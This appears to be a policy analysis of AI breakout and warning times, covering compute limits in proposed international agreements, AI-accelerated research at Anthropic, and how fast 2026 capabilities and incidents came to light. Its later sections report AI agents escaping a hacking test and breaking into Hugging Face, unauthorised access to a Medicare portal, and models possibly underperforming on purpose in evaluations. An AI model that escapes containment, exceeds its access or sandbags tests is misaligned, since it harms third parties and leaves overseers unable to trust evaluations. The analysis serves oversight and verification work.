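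### Why months mislead when progress speeds up

If two countries each gain 15 index points a year, a four-month lag is a gap of 5 points. If both double their pace, the same lag becomes a gap of 10 points. The lag reported in headlines would be unchanged, although the leader would be twice as far ahead in capability.

The problem is worse if only the leader speeds up, for example from 15 points a year to 30 while the follower stays at 15.

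| Months after the leader speeds up | Gap (points) | Lag (months) | Months to close the gap at the follower's pace if the leader stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 10 | 4 | 8 |
| 8 | 15 | 6 | 12 |
| 12 | 20 | 8 | 16 |

For the first four months the lag doesn't move, even though the gap doubles. Until month 4, the follower is still retracing ground that the leader covered at the old speed. An analyst who watches only the lag will learn of the acceleration late, and by then the catch-up time has already doubled. (The last column ignores copying, which in Gan's model supplies most of the follower's progress.)

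Real scores show the same difference between the two measures. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, June 2026) used a different index, from the firm Artificial Analysis, and found that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from only 3.4 months earlier. But GLM-5.2 scored 51 on that index, while the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. Estimating breakout time requires both numbers and each side's current pace.

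### Matching an old result with less compute

Researchers express algorithmic progress as a yearly gain in efficiency. At 3x a year, a developer needs a third as much training compute to reach a given level as it did a year earlier. Common estimates are about 3x and about 6x. Estimates of catch-up progress, meaning how quickly later developers can match what someone has already achieved, range from 16x to 60x. The 60x figure is the headline estimate of a December 2025 analysis by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

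The estimates differ largely because they measure different things. The low estimates mostly cover better methods for the first and largest stage of training. Estimates that include later stages, in which developers refine a model's reasoning and behaviour, are higher. Catch-up estimates are higher still because a follower can train on the leader's outputs, copy published methods and skip experiments that failed elsewhere.

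The measured drop in compute also depends on the choice of starting model. According to Epoch AI's table, xAI trained Grok 4 with about 5 × 10²⁶ calculations, and the model scored 147.4 in July 2025. Less than seven months later, Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 with about 5.8 × 10²⁴, or 86 times less compute. But OpenAI's GPT-5 had beaten Grok 4 within a month using about an eighth of its compute, so Grok 4 had used far more than its score required. Kimi K2.5 used about 11 times less compute than GPT-5, which scored nearly 2 points higher. Epoch labels both American compute figures speculative, so these ratios are rough.

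The spread matters a great deal for a project with few chips. Suppose a result once needed a certain amount of compute and a project has one hundredth of it. With a yearly gain of *g*, the project can match the result after

ln(100) / ln(*g*) years

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Years until one hundredth of the compute is enough |
|---|---|
| 3x | 4.2 |
| 6x | 2.6 |
| 16x | 1.7 |
| 60x | 1.1 |

An agreement capping training at one hundredth of today's largest run would therefore keep today's best capabilities out of reach for between 13 months and four years.

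This calculation applies only to a capability level that somebody has already reached. If nobody has built a decisive system, its compute requirement is unknown and there is nothing to copy, so a project trying to build one can't count on the catch-up rates. Those rates probably won't hold through a long pause either, because the lower rates are a better guide once followers have absorbed what the leaders know. The high rates matter most just after a leader builds something dangerous, because they determine how soon others can build it too.

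### Is AI speeding up AI research?

All these rates could change if AI systems do more of the research. For most of 2026, the evidence on this was indirect. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had been running an experiment on programmers' productivity, but in February it judged the new data unreliable (METR, 2026). More developers were declining to take part because they did not want to work without AI, which probably lowered the measured speed-up.

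Surveys, by contrast, probably overstate the gains from AI. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, participants reported a median increase of 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work and 3 times in its speed. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reports that the median Anthropic researcher claimed in February to be twice as productive with Claude Opus 4.6, and that the average for its successor, Mythos Preview, was four times. Todd doubts that the gains were this large because METR had earlier found that software engineers greatly overestimated theirs. METR (2026) also criticised Anthropic's February case on automated research, partly because the company had counted a missing survey answer as a "no".

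Code output is a less subjective measure but hard to interpret. In an analysis published by METR (2026) in July, Thomas Kwa inferred from the growth in Anthropic's code that its researchers had become more than twice as productive. His range was 2.3 to 2.7 times, after allowing for AI speeding up unimportant code more than important code. But AI may write longer code for the same job, or code that nobody would have bothered to write before. Kwa says others at METR disagree with him. Even if he is right, a laboratory whose researchers are twice as productive may not progress twice as fast, because their experiments still have to wait for chips.

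The most direct evidence came in November 2026 from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Between 12 August and 29 October, METR staff examined Anthropic's internal data, including scores for unreleased models, and held about fifteen interviews. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3.

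The main public support for that conclusion is Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). That interval doesn't include uncertainty about method. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise.

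METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Its subjective guess was that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the current speed-up. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may overstate the real improvement. In informal polls, which METR treated as very weak evidence, employees said the newest internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work.

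Anthropic's published figures were lower. Its technical report on Haiku 5.5 put the speedup at 1.7 times, excluding the newest unreleased models. In August the company had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that a private version of the technical report put the central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's view that the public report understated the acceleration. OpenAI has no comparable measurement, but it aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

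Outsiders can't settle the disagreement because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reprints a statement by Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish, who accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check but said the details could show other laboratories how to go faster. His fear is reasonable because followers gain a lot by copying. The public evidence makes some acceleration at Anthropic likely, but it is too limited to distinguish a speed-up by a factor of 1.4 from one by a factor of 2, and it covers only one company.

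Forecasts are even less certain. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop further progress within 12 months, but its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the work. In lectures published with Wiblin, Paul Christiano, a board member of the OpenAI Foundation, says he expects much faster gains within a year or two as AI automates AI research.

### What acceleration does to breakout time

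The earlier example had a 12-month dash, a 4-month detection delay and a 3-month response time. Suppose an analyst estimated the 12 months from the pace before October 2025. The table shows the effect of METR's different figures if all the work in the dash speeds up equally.

| Speed-up | Where the figure comes from | Breakout time (months) | Warning time | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | Lowest alternative analysis | 10.9 | 6.9 | 3.9 |
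| 1.4 | All developers' models included | 8.6 | 4.6 | 1.6 |
| 1.9 | Main benchmark estimate | 6.3 | 2.3 | −0.7 |
| 3 | High end of METR's judgement | 4 | 0 | −3 |

The margin falls to zero at a speed-up of about 1.7, well inside the range that METR considers plausible. Whether a warning would arrive in time could therefore depend on how a dispute over statistical method at a single company is resolved.

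However, not all of a dash speeds up. If 4 of the 12 months are spent building a data centre, which AI can't speed up, then making the other 8 months of work 1.9 times faster cuts breakout time to 8.2 months and leaves a margin of 1.2 months. Physical bottlenecks therefore become more useful to an overseer as research gets faster, because they take up a growing share of the dash.

If the pace keeps rising during the dash, breakout time falls further. Work that would take 12 months at the old pace would take 6 months at a steady double pace, and about 5 months if the pace started at double and then doubled again over a year. The starting pace matters more here than the later growth, so an overseer gains most by frequently updating its estimate of the current pace.

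Acceleration can also shorten a leader's breakout time while lengthening the time a follower needs to catch up. This happens when the leader keeps its best models inside the company and so benefits from them first. The follower's government would then have less time to react and less hope of winning by racing, a combination that favours sabotage in the earlier example. If the follower can copy the models or methods quickly, both sides' breakout times fall.

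### Work without a public score

Public indices cover only models that outsiders can test. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4, between July and October 2026. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos Preview 54.8% on a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers. The newest internal models also changed how the trend looked. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, also by thezvi, points out that someone with only the public models could argue that Anthropic had made one unusual jump and otherwise kept to its old pace.

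Unreleased models also distort measured lags. If a leader uses each model internally for three months before releasing it and a follower releases immediately, a public lag of four months is an actual lag of seven. If the follower holds models back and the leader doesn't, the actual lag is shorter than the public one. A project that never releases anything has no public score, so a large lead over every known rival is not evidence that there are no secret ones.

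Speed is also a poor sign of intent. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down, while METR was finding that his company had roughly doubled its pace. The same scores could come from a company trying to win, one keeping up with competitors, or one whose tools had improved.

A government also can't tell from a gap in points whether a lead is decisive. Epoch compares the 8-point gap between closed and open models to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. A difference of that size can matter a great deal to a customer choosing a model, but no score on Epoch's index marks the point at which a rival loses the ability to retaliate or recover.

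## Estimates of how long a hidden AI project would take

A hidden project has no public scores, so an estimate of its breakout time must start from its inputs. Breakout time depends on how many chips the project obtains, which models and methods it starts with, how fast it can do research, and what capability it aims for. Warning time also depends on the chance each month that somebody finds the project.

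Two proposed international agreements are based on very different views of these inputs. MIRI's November 2025 proposal would halt the development of more powerful AI and require the registration of any cluster of more than 16 H100 chips. Plan A, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, describes a scenario in which development continues slowly under joint American and Chinese supervision. The AI Futures Project thinks such an agreement could withstand a cheater with 500,000 H100-equivalents.

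### How many chips a cheat could hide

The AI Futures Project's *Plan A* describes a scenario in which the US and China agree in 2029 to declare their chips, pause training and inspect each other's data centres. Its covert-project supplement estimates that China could hide 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI compute (an 80% interval) if it began diverting chips a year before the deal. The estimate assumes that both sides are competent. It covers what China could acquire "without the US getting unambiguous evidence of violation", so American officials might still have suspicions.

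The median estimate is that the diversion would give the project 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before any allowance for detection. The branch of the scenario where China cheats assumes 500,000. The scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents in the world at the start of 2029, so the estimate's interval runs from 200,000 to 2.8 million, which includes both counts. A test of whether the agreement is safe should use 1.5 million and treat detection as a separate step.

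Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, gives a third figure in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). He says the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips, which would leave 1.5%, or 3 million chips, hidden. That is slightly above the top of the supplement's interval. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), an explainer from a Japanese consultancy, describes a more optimistic outcome in the scenario's main text. Investigators fail to trace about 1% of chip sales, then find half of the missing chips with satellite images. The governments offer cash and amnesty to anyone who reveals the rest.

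Estimates of chip smuggling can be used to check these numbers. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, despite American export controls. The median estimate is 660,000, about a third of China's compute. If China has 15% of the world's compute, as Miailhe states without a citation, the smuggled chips would be 5% of the world total, more than three times the top of Plan A's interval.

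The comparison is harsh on Plan A, because the smuggling took place over more than one year and a company can use smuggled chips quite openly inside China. Even so, smugglers have probably already brought in as many chips as the authors worry about. The authors' low percentages depend on much better enforcement than the United States had by 2025.

### What those chips could do

MIRI's agreement sets its limits in operations, the individual calculations a chip performs during training. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and put runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ under monitoring. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, of which a training run might use 40%:

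16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 6.4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second

10²⁴ ÷ (6.4 × 10¹⁵) = 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds, or about five years

The table repeats the calculation for larger stocks of chips and adds a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations, roughly what Epoch AI estimates xAI used to train Grok 4. The calculation assumes that all the chips can work together on one run.

| H100-equivalents | 10²² operations | 10²⁴ operations | 5 × 10²⁶ operations |
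|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years | 2,500 years |
| 2,800 | 2.5 hours | 10 days | 14 years |
| 500,000 | 50 seconds | 1.4 hours | 29 days |
| 1.5 million | 17 seconds | 28 minutes | 10 days |

The second row shows the smallest holding that, according to Hamamoto, Plan A's inspectors would try to account for in the first year. A company holding slightly less could exceed the limit in MIRI's ban in ten days. Plan A tolerates this because it relies on a small project being slower than the legal ones, whereas MIRI wants no one to be able to do dangerous training.

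One critic of MIRI's proposal calls the 16-chip limit too low. He points out that runs of 5 × 10²⁶ operations have not caused a catastrophe, and that 16 chips would need about two thousand years to match one. But the limit has to hold for as long as the agreement lasts, while methods improve. If efficiency rises threefold a year, 10²⁴ operations will achieve five years from now what takes about 2.4 × 10²⁶ today. A limit that looks far too strict when the agreement is signed could therefore be merely cautious five years later.

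The 1.4 hours in the table covers only the final run, so the breakout time would be longer. Before that run, a project has to assemble its site and data and try many methods on a smaller scale, most of which will fail. Afterwards it has to refine the model and test whether it works.

Plan A's assumptions imply that the final training run takes up only a small part of the time needed to develop superintelligence. In the scenario, about half the world's compute in early 2029, or 100 million H100-equivalents, goes to AI research. That much compute could repeat Grok 4's training in three and a half hours, and a run a hundred times larger would take two weeks. Yet if nobody slows down, the scenario allows about a year between AI that automates coding and superintelligence, with most of that year spent on research and experiments. These are assumptions rather than measurements, but anyone who estimates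 a hidden project's length from training time alone would have to explain why laboratories with far more chips take so much longer.

MIRI's thresholds are therefore more useful for identifying violations than for estimating how long a hidden project would take. An unregistered cluster of 200 chips is a violation regardless of what its owner could have done with it.

### From chips to years

To estimate how long a hidden project would take from the number of chips it has, an analyst needs to know how much a shortage of compute slows research. The AI Futures Project's best guess is that an intelligence explosion with a tenth of the compute would take six times as long, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8 times.

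Suppose a leading company with 20 million H100-equivalents, a fifth of the research compute in the scenario, could go from automated coding to superintelligence in one year. If the rule also holds for shortages larger or smaller than tenfold, a hidden project would need

6^(log₁₀(20 million ÷ hidden chips)) years

The table gives the result for the chip counts above, using the middle and both ends of the interval for the slowdown.

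| Hidden H100-equivalents | 3.5 times slower per tenfold cut | 6 times slower | 8 times slower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 12 years | 36 years | 64 years |
| 500,000 | 7 years | 18 years | 28 years |
| 1.5 million | 4 years | 7.5 years | 10 years |
| 2.8 million | 3 years | 5 years | 6 years |

Alexander reports that the authors expect a hidden project to need "somewhere north of a decade" to gain a decisive advantage. One reader of the scenario estimated that the Chinese project would reach superintelligence in about 2044, some fourteen years after the pause takes full effect. Both figures are close to the rule's estimate for 500,000 chips. With 1.5 million chips, the central estimate falls below ten years. Estimates in the full table range from 3 to 64 years.

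The calculation leaves out some things that would slow the project, such as the work needed to reach automated coding and the difficulty of replacing chips that fail. It also leaves out the project's biggest source of help, which is public research. Plan A makes almost all AI research public, so the hidden team could read about new methods instead of discovering them. The reader who gave the 2044 date asked why, in that case, a year of work would take the Chinese project more than ten years. The authors replied that compute is a key driver of progress and the project would have very little of it.

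That answer is good for methods that help only in huge training runs, but weaker for methods that work on a few thousand chips. In the discussion under the AI Futures Project's announcement, one participant expected researchers to publish a method so efficient that modest hardware would be enough for a superhuman system. Another estimated that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale. If the first participant is right, an overseer could learn almost nothing about how much time is left by counting chips.

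The AI Futures Project says that members of its team had different intuitions about hidden projects and that substantial uncertainty remains. It wants research on how much software progress would slow if regulators limited large experiments, and on methods that help only at large scale and would therefore benefit only legal projects. It is uncertain about the slowdown mostly because it does not know how fast software is improving now.

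The estimate also depends on which capability the project is after. Alexander estimates the time to a decisive strategic advantage, but a project that wanted help with biological weapons might finish years earlier. The AI available to everyone else matters too. In Plan A, legal AI systems match the best human experts by 2035, and a hidden project has to outdo a world that is using them. One Plan A author argues that a hidden project with 100,000 chips would give its owner little advantage in that world, but might give it a real one under an indefinite halt, when nobody else was advancing. A commenter disagreed, arguing that a secret superintelligence would probably still have to manufacture robots, chips or drones before it could dominate anyone, and that the factories would stand out in a world that had few of them.

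### When existing models can already do the research

MIRI's view that automated research could make breakout time very short is largely compatible with an estimate of more than a decade, because the two mostly assume different starting points.

The estimates in the last table assume that a year of work remains at a leading company's pace. If governments signed the agreement when only a month of that work remained, a hidden project with 500,000 chips would need about 18 months rather than 18 years, and one with 1.5 million chips would need seven and a half months. In the Plan A scenario, the deal begins a year before AI can automate coding. One of Plan A's authors says he would be much more worried about hidden projects if the deal began once AI could automate coding.

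This is why MIRI raises the question of rolling capabilities back. If the models that exist when an agreement is signed can already do most of the research needed to build dangerous AI, freezing development would leave every party close to building it. Withdrawing those models would leave a party that breaks the agreement with more work to do.

A rollback, in which governments delete their most capable models, is hard to verify. A government could secretly keep a copy of its best model while the others lost theirs. Researchers would also remember what had worked. Deleting models might still help against smaller groups that never had a copy, but it is prudent to assume that a rival state that cheats would start with the best model it had when it signed the agreement.

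A hidden project might also start with someone else's model. Plan A assumes that by January 2030 the participants are confident they can prevent the theft of *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model, and the AI Futures Project says they could stay paused until they were confident. Even without stealing the weights, a hidden project could train its own model on the outputs of a better one. The AI Futures Project is still looking for better ways to put an upper bound on how much a hidden project would gain from doing this.

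The date an agreement is signed matters at least as much as the number of hidden chips. Cutting the hidden stock from 1.5 million chips to 500,000 makes breakout time 2.4 times as long, while signing when twelve months of work remain, rather than one, makes it twelve times as long.

### The chips an agreement allows

Tom Davidson, who researches AI takeoff at Forethought, has a different worry about Plan A, which lets the world's stock of chips grow while its rules keep most of them away from the research that would set off an intelligence explosion. He calls this extra compute "dry tinder" because its owners could quickly redirect it if the rules broke down. The same process shrinks the response window in Gan's model, but Plan A involves far more chips. Hamamoto reports that the scenario's world has 60 billion H100-equivalents by 2034, 300 times as many as at the start of 2029.

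If more compute speeds up research as much as less compute slows it, ten times the chips would cut a 12-month dash to two months. With a response time of three months, the margin would be −1 month even if every rival detected the dash on its first day.

The AI Futures Project concedes that a version of Plan A could address this by limiting compute instead of algorithms, and says that such a version would be easier to enforce. In reply to another commenter, it explains that it lets compute grow because algorithms spread to hidden projects and compute does not. A hidden project with a fixed stock of chips falls further behind as legal projects build larger data centres, but it can copy any better methods they develop. Growth in compute is also easier to reverse, because a government can switch off a data centre but nobody can recall a published method.

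The two arguments concern different failures, secret cheating and the open collapse of the agreement. If legal compute grows tenfold, a hidden project becomes ten times weaker by comparison, but an open dash after a collapse becomes six times faster. The better choice depends on which failure is more likely. Alexander ranks the collapse of the deal above hidden chips among the risks of going too slowly. He cites New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, which Russia suspended in 2023 and which expired in 2026. If his ranking is right, Davidson's objection should outweigh the leakage of algorithms, and limiting compute is the safer design.

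A participant in the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement estimated, without giving a calculation, that heavy restrictions on the supply of compute would gain 15 to 30 years "in many" cases, even with algorithms still improving. Hidden projects would also benefit from those improvements, so this design only works if there are fewer untraced chips at the start.

Plan A includes a safeguard called "mutually assured compute destruction". In Hamamoto's account, each side builds its new data centres within the other's military reach, China's in Canada and America's in Mongolia. If the deal collapses, the host's side moves to seize the chips and the owner destroys them first. This would leave neither side with those chips, and because both sides prepare in advance, the response time could be very short. But unlike a limit on compute, it requires leaders to destroy an enormous investment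 in the first days of a crisis, when each will still hope to save the agreement.

### How quickly someone would notice

The estimate of more than a decade assumes that nobody finds the project once it is running. Plan A says somebody very probably would find a project of that size. It says detection is more likely still if inspectors have technologies that do not yet exist, such as reliable lie detectors and AI auditors that can check a site without revealing its secrets.

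Whether a hidden project would "very probably" be detected in time depends on how long it lasts. The table shows the probability of detection at least three months before the project ends, which leaves time for the response. It uses the breakout times worked out above and three constant monthly chances of detection.

| Monthly chance of detection | Breakout in 7.5 months | 18 months | 7.5 years | 18 years |
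|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 14% | 58% | 88% |
| 2% | 9% | 26% | 83% | 99% |
| 5% | 21% | 54% | 99% | over 99% |

Inspectors who find 2% of hidden projects each month would almost certainly catch one that took 18 years, but would miss three out of four that took 18 months. An agreement signed early can work with fairly poor detection, but one signed late needs better detection than any in the table.

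Chip records can reveal a project before it trains anything, but investigators have been slow to extract findings from them. C4ADS, a research organisation that investigates illicit networks, used Chinese government records, trade data and corporate data to trace restricted Nvidia chips. It found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 of these chips between July 2025 and January 2026, for $1.7 million. It published the findings in its *AI Chips Fact Sheet* in July 2026, six to twelve months after the purchases.

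Finding as few as 56 chips is impressive, since they would make only three clusters above MIRI's limit. But the indictments and press investigations on public record account for nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China, less than half of Epoch AI's median estimate of the total. If an agreement required both buyers and sellers to declare their transactions, inspectors could compare the two lists as they came in. Plan A still allows about a year for the first full count.

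Power use is a good way to detect large sites. An H100 is rated at 700 watts, so 500,000 of them would draw 350 megawatts before cooling. Satellites can spot a data centre and its power supply during construction, which takes at least four months by Finke's figures, so the warning could come before the first training run. But newer chips do more work per watt, so the same computing capacity uses less power each year and becomes harder to detect. Sixteen H100s draw about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as a fast home charger for an electric car, so satellites and electricity companies could not enforce MIRI's limit.

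**Inspections** could be the fastest way to detect a violation at a declared site. Resident inspectors might notice missing chips or a forbidden training run within days, but the monitoring technology they need is not ready, and Alexander expects it to take one or two years. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising a podcast interview with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, say engineers should be building verification devices and kits that restrict a data centre to running existing models. At an undeclared site, inspectors can do nothing until another source gives them the location, and the host government may then dispute their right to enter.

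Intelligence can supply that address, but governments often have reasons to keep it secret. In February 2026 a senior American official told Reuters that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, possibly violating export controls, and that the chips were probably at one of its data centres. By then the model was finished and its release was expected within days. The United States may have known for months, so the announcement date sets only an upper limit on how long it took to detect the chips. For an ally that learned of them from the news, the delay was the entire training run. An agreement with many members needs rules on how soon a government must share such a finding, and with whom.

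**Whistleblowers** can report a project from its first day, and they know things satellites can't see, such as the project's purpose. If each of 200 employees has a 0.1% chance per year of coming forward, the chance that at least one does is 18% per year, or about 1.7% per month. Plan A's cash rewards and amnesty are meant to raise that chance. Inspectors would still need time to check a report, because a disgruntled employee or a rival's agent could make one up.

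These chances don't simply add up, because a state that can hide its purchases from investigators is probably also good at choosing loyal staff. Projects that escape one source are therefore more likely to escape the others. The monthly chance of detection may also fall as the dash goes on, because investigators have their best opportunity while a project is buying chips and building a site, and there is less to find afterward.

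Automated research would make detection even less likely. If AI systems let 20 people do the work of 200, the annual chance of a whistleblower falls from 18% to 2%. An analyst who shortens the breakout time to allow for automation should therefore also lower the monthly chance of detection.

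## How long detection and deployment took in 2026

The monthly chances of detection in the last table are assumptions. Nobody can check them against experience, because no government is publicly known to have caught another in a secret dash for AI. Several AI companies provided a partial substitute in 2026 by publishing dates for their models' capabilities and their agents' unauthorized actions.

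The dates give two intervals. The first runs from the day a developer recognises a capability to the day it releases the model. If the developer announces its finding at once, this is the warning time everyone else gets. The second is a kind of detection delay, which runs from an event, such as an agent breaking into another company's network, both to the day somebody notices and to the day outsiders hear of it.

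### From finding a capability to releasing it

OpenAI rates its models under its own Preparedness Framework. A model reaches Critical, the top level for hacking, if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. According to *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI concluded on the night of 6 August that it could not rule out this level for Astra, a model still in development, and told the public the next day. On 1 September, OpenAI classified Astra as Critical in *Path to Astra* (2026), the first of its models at that level. Two days later it began releasing the model as GPT-6 Astra.

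| Start of the interval | Date | Days until release began on 3 September |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI concludes that it cannot rule out Critical | 6 August | 28 |
| OpenAI tells the public | 7 August | 27 |
| OpenAI classifies the model as Critical | 1 September | 2 |

A government had 27 days if it treated the first statement as a warning, but two if it waited for confirmation. A government that waited also had no date to plan for, because OpenAI declined to give one on 1 September, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). An agency that needed 14 days to agree on a countermeasure and carry it out would have finished 13 days early in the first case and 12 days late in the second.

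The wait produced better evidence. By 1 September Astra had broken out of the protected area of a hardened web browser and run commands on the underlying computer. It had also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to take full control of it. An official who wanted proof before acting would have found it in those results, but would have waited 25 of the 27 days for them.

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) reports that OpenAI released the model in stages, first to a limited set of organisations and within days to paying ChatGPT users. OpenAI kept the most advanced hacking abilities for a small group of testers, so criminals couldn't get them on 3 September without defeating the safeguards.

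The 27 days also don't measure how fast OpenAI could have released Astra. The company says it delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened and tested protections, which it had been adding to with each launch since February. The delays lengthened the interval and the earlier work shortened it, but the dates alone don't show by how much. As an indication of the work involved, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts in one test to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

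The next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, was never released. OpenAI said on 28 September that it was holding the model back. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying that it "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. An average that covered only released models would omit this case and make release look more automatic than it was.

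GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November. thezvi notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that it was OpenAI's first public model to reach the High level for AI self-improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied the model, has the same date as the release, so anyone who learned of the finding from the card had no advance warning. The shared date is only weak evidence of haste, because OpenAI had built safeguards for a Critical model just two months earlier and says it strengthened them for this one.

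In April, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations instead of the public. A single release date would be misleading, because those organisations had the model while everyone else was still waiting for it.

### When outside evaluators reported

Outsiders usually get their earliest warning from the developer's own statement, but they have reason to want independent testing. When OpenAI announced its finding on 7 August, it said that government agencies and AI safety organisations would test Astra's capabilities. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, includes evaluations by AISI and by Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour. If the evaluators started after the announcement, they had less than four weeks to do this work.

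The table lists when readers could see the results.

| Model | Evaluator | Release began | Results published | Days after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | METR | April (selected organisations) | 8 May | about 30 |
| GPT-6 Astra | AISI and Apollo Research, in the system card | 3 September | 3 September | 0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | AISI, hardest hacking test | 3 September | 1 December | 89 |
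| GPT-6.2 Astra | AISI and Irregular, in the system card | 17 November | 17 November | 0 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | AISI, hardest hacking test | 17 November | 1 December | 14 |

None of these results gave the public warning before release. METR tested an early version of Mythos Preview in March, and its result appeared five to ten weeks later. The evaluators and developers knew sooner, and a government with its own testing institute may have too. The table therefore gives the delay for the public and foreign governments, which is longer than the delay for the country doing the testing.

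The 89-day case is the most troubling. It involved a test called Zero Energy, a simulated company network in which AISI chose not to plant a route for an attacker. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building the test and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, once in 5 hours and 18 minutes for about $50. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it finished, and GPT-5.6 Sol in none.

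OpenAI had been selling a model since 3 September with an ability that the AI Security Institute (AISI), a specialist government body, did not expect to see that year. Customers could not readily use this ability because the model had hacking safeguards. AISI ran its test with those safeguards switched off, as it explains in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Some of the delay before AISI reported the ability may have come from building the test and writing up the results. But evaluators can't recognise an ability until they have a test hard enough to reveal it, and by then a developer may have had it for months.

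Evaluators may disagree even when they have a test for a capability. OpenAI's own biological tests of GPT-6.2 Astra found little progress since GPT-6 Astra, while the outside firm Sequitur Research found large improvements. thezvi thinks the most likely explanation is that the model recognized some of the tests and did worse on them than it could have. This is a guess, but a reasonable one to investigate. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that GPT-6 Astra could deliberately underperform in tests without detection when researchers pushed it to. If a model did this uninstructed, its developer would record the capability later than it appeared, and every interval in these tables would start too late.

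### How long incidents went unnoticed or unreported

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a hacking test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Hugging Face's dates, given in Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the agents entered its production systems on 11 July, and the company cut off their access on 13 July. Three days later the company disclosed the attack without knowing who was behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

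OpenAI took longer to find out, although the agents were its own. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs the dates from a talk the company gave. On 16 July the company asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI. On 19 July it discovered that agents had broken into its own infrastructure. The next day it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials, learned that they had already been cancelled because of the attack, and realised that the two incidents were the same. On 21 July it publicly identified itself as the source of the attack.

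| Event | Began | What happened next | Date | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack | 11 July | Hugging Face detects the intrusion | about 11 July | about 0 |
| | | Hugging Face stops the intrusion | 13 July | 2 |
| | | OpenAI links it to its own agents | 20 July | 9 |
| | | The public learns who was responsible | 21 July | 10 |
| | | Outside reviewers publish | 26 August | 46 |
| Medicare portal access | 18 June | OpenAI tells the US government | 10 September | 84 |
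| Anthropic test breaches (earliest) | April | Anthropic tells the public | 30 July | 91–120 |

Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, so it must have noticed the intrusion at about the time the agents entered its production systems. Hugging Face knew what was happening but not whose agents were responsible. OpenAI took nine days to connect the attack to its own agents, even though it could see their activity. Similarly, a government watching for a dash might notice the effects of a powerful new system, such as a wave of unusually skilled intrusions, without knowing which country or company had built it, and it couldn't aim a countermeasure until it found out.

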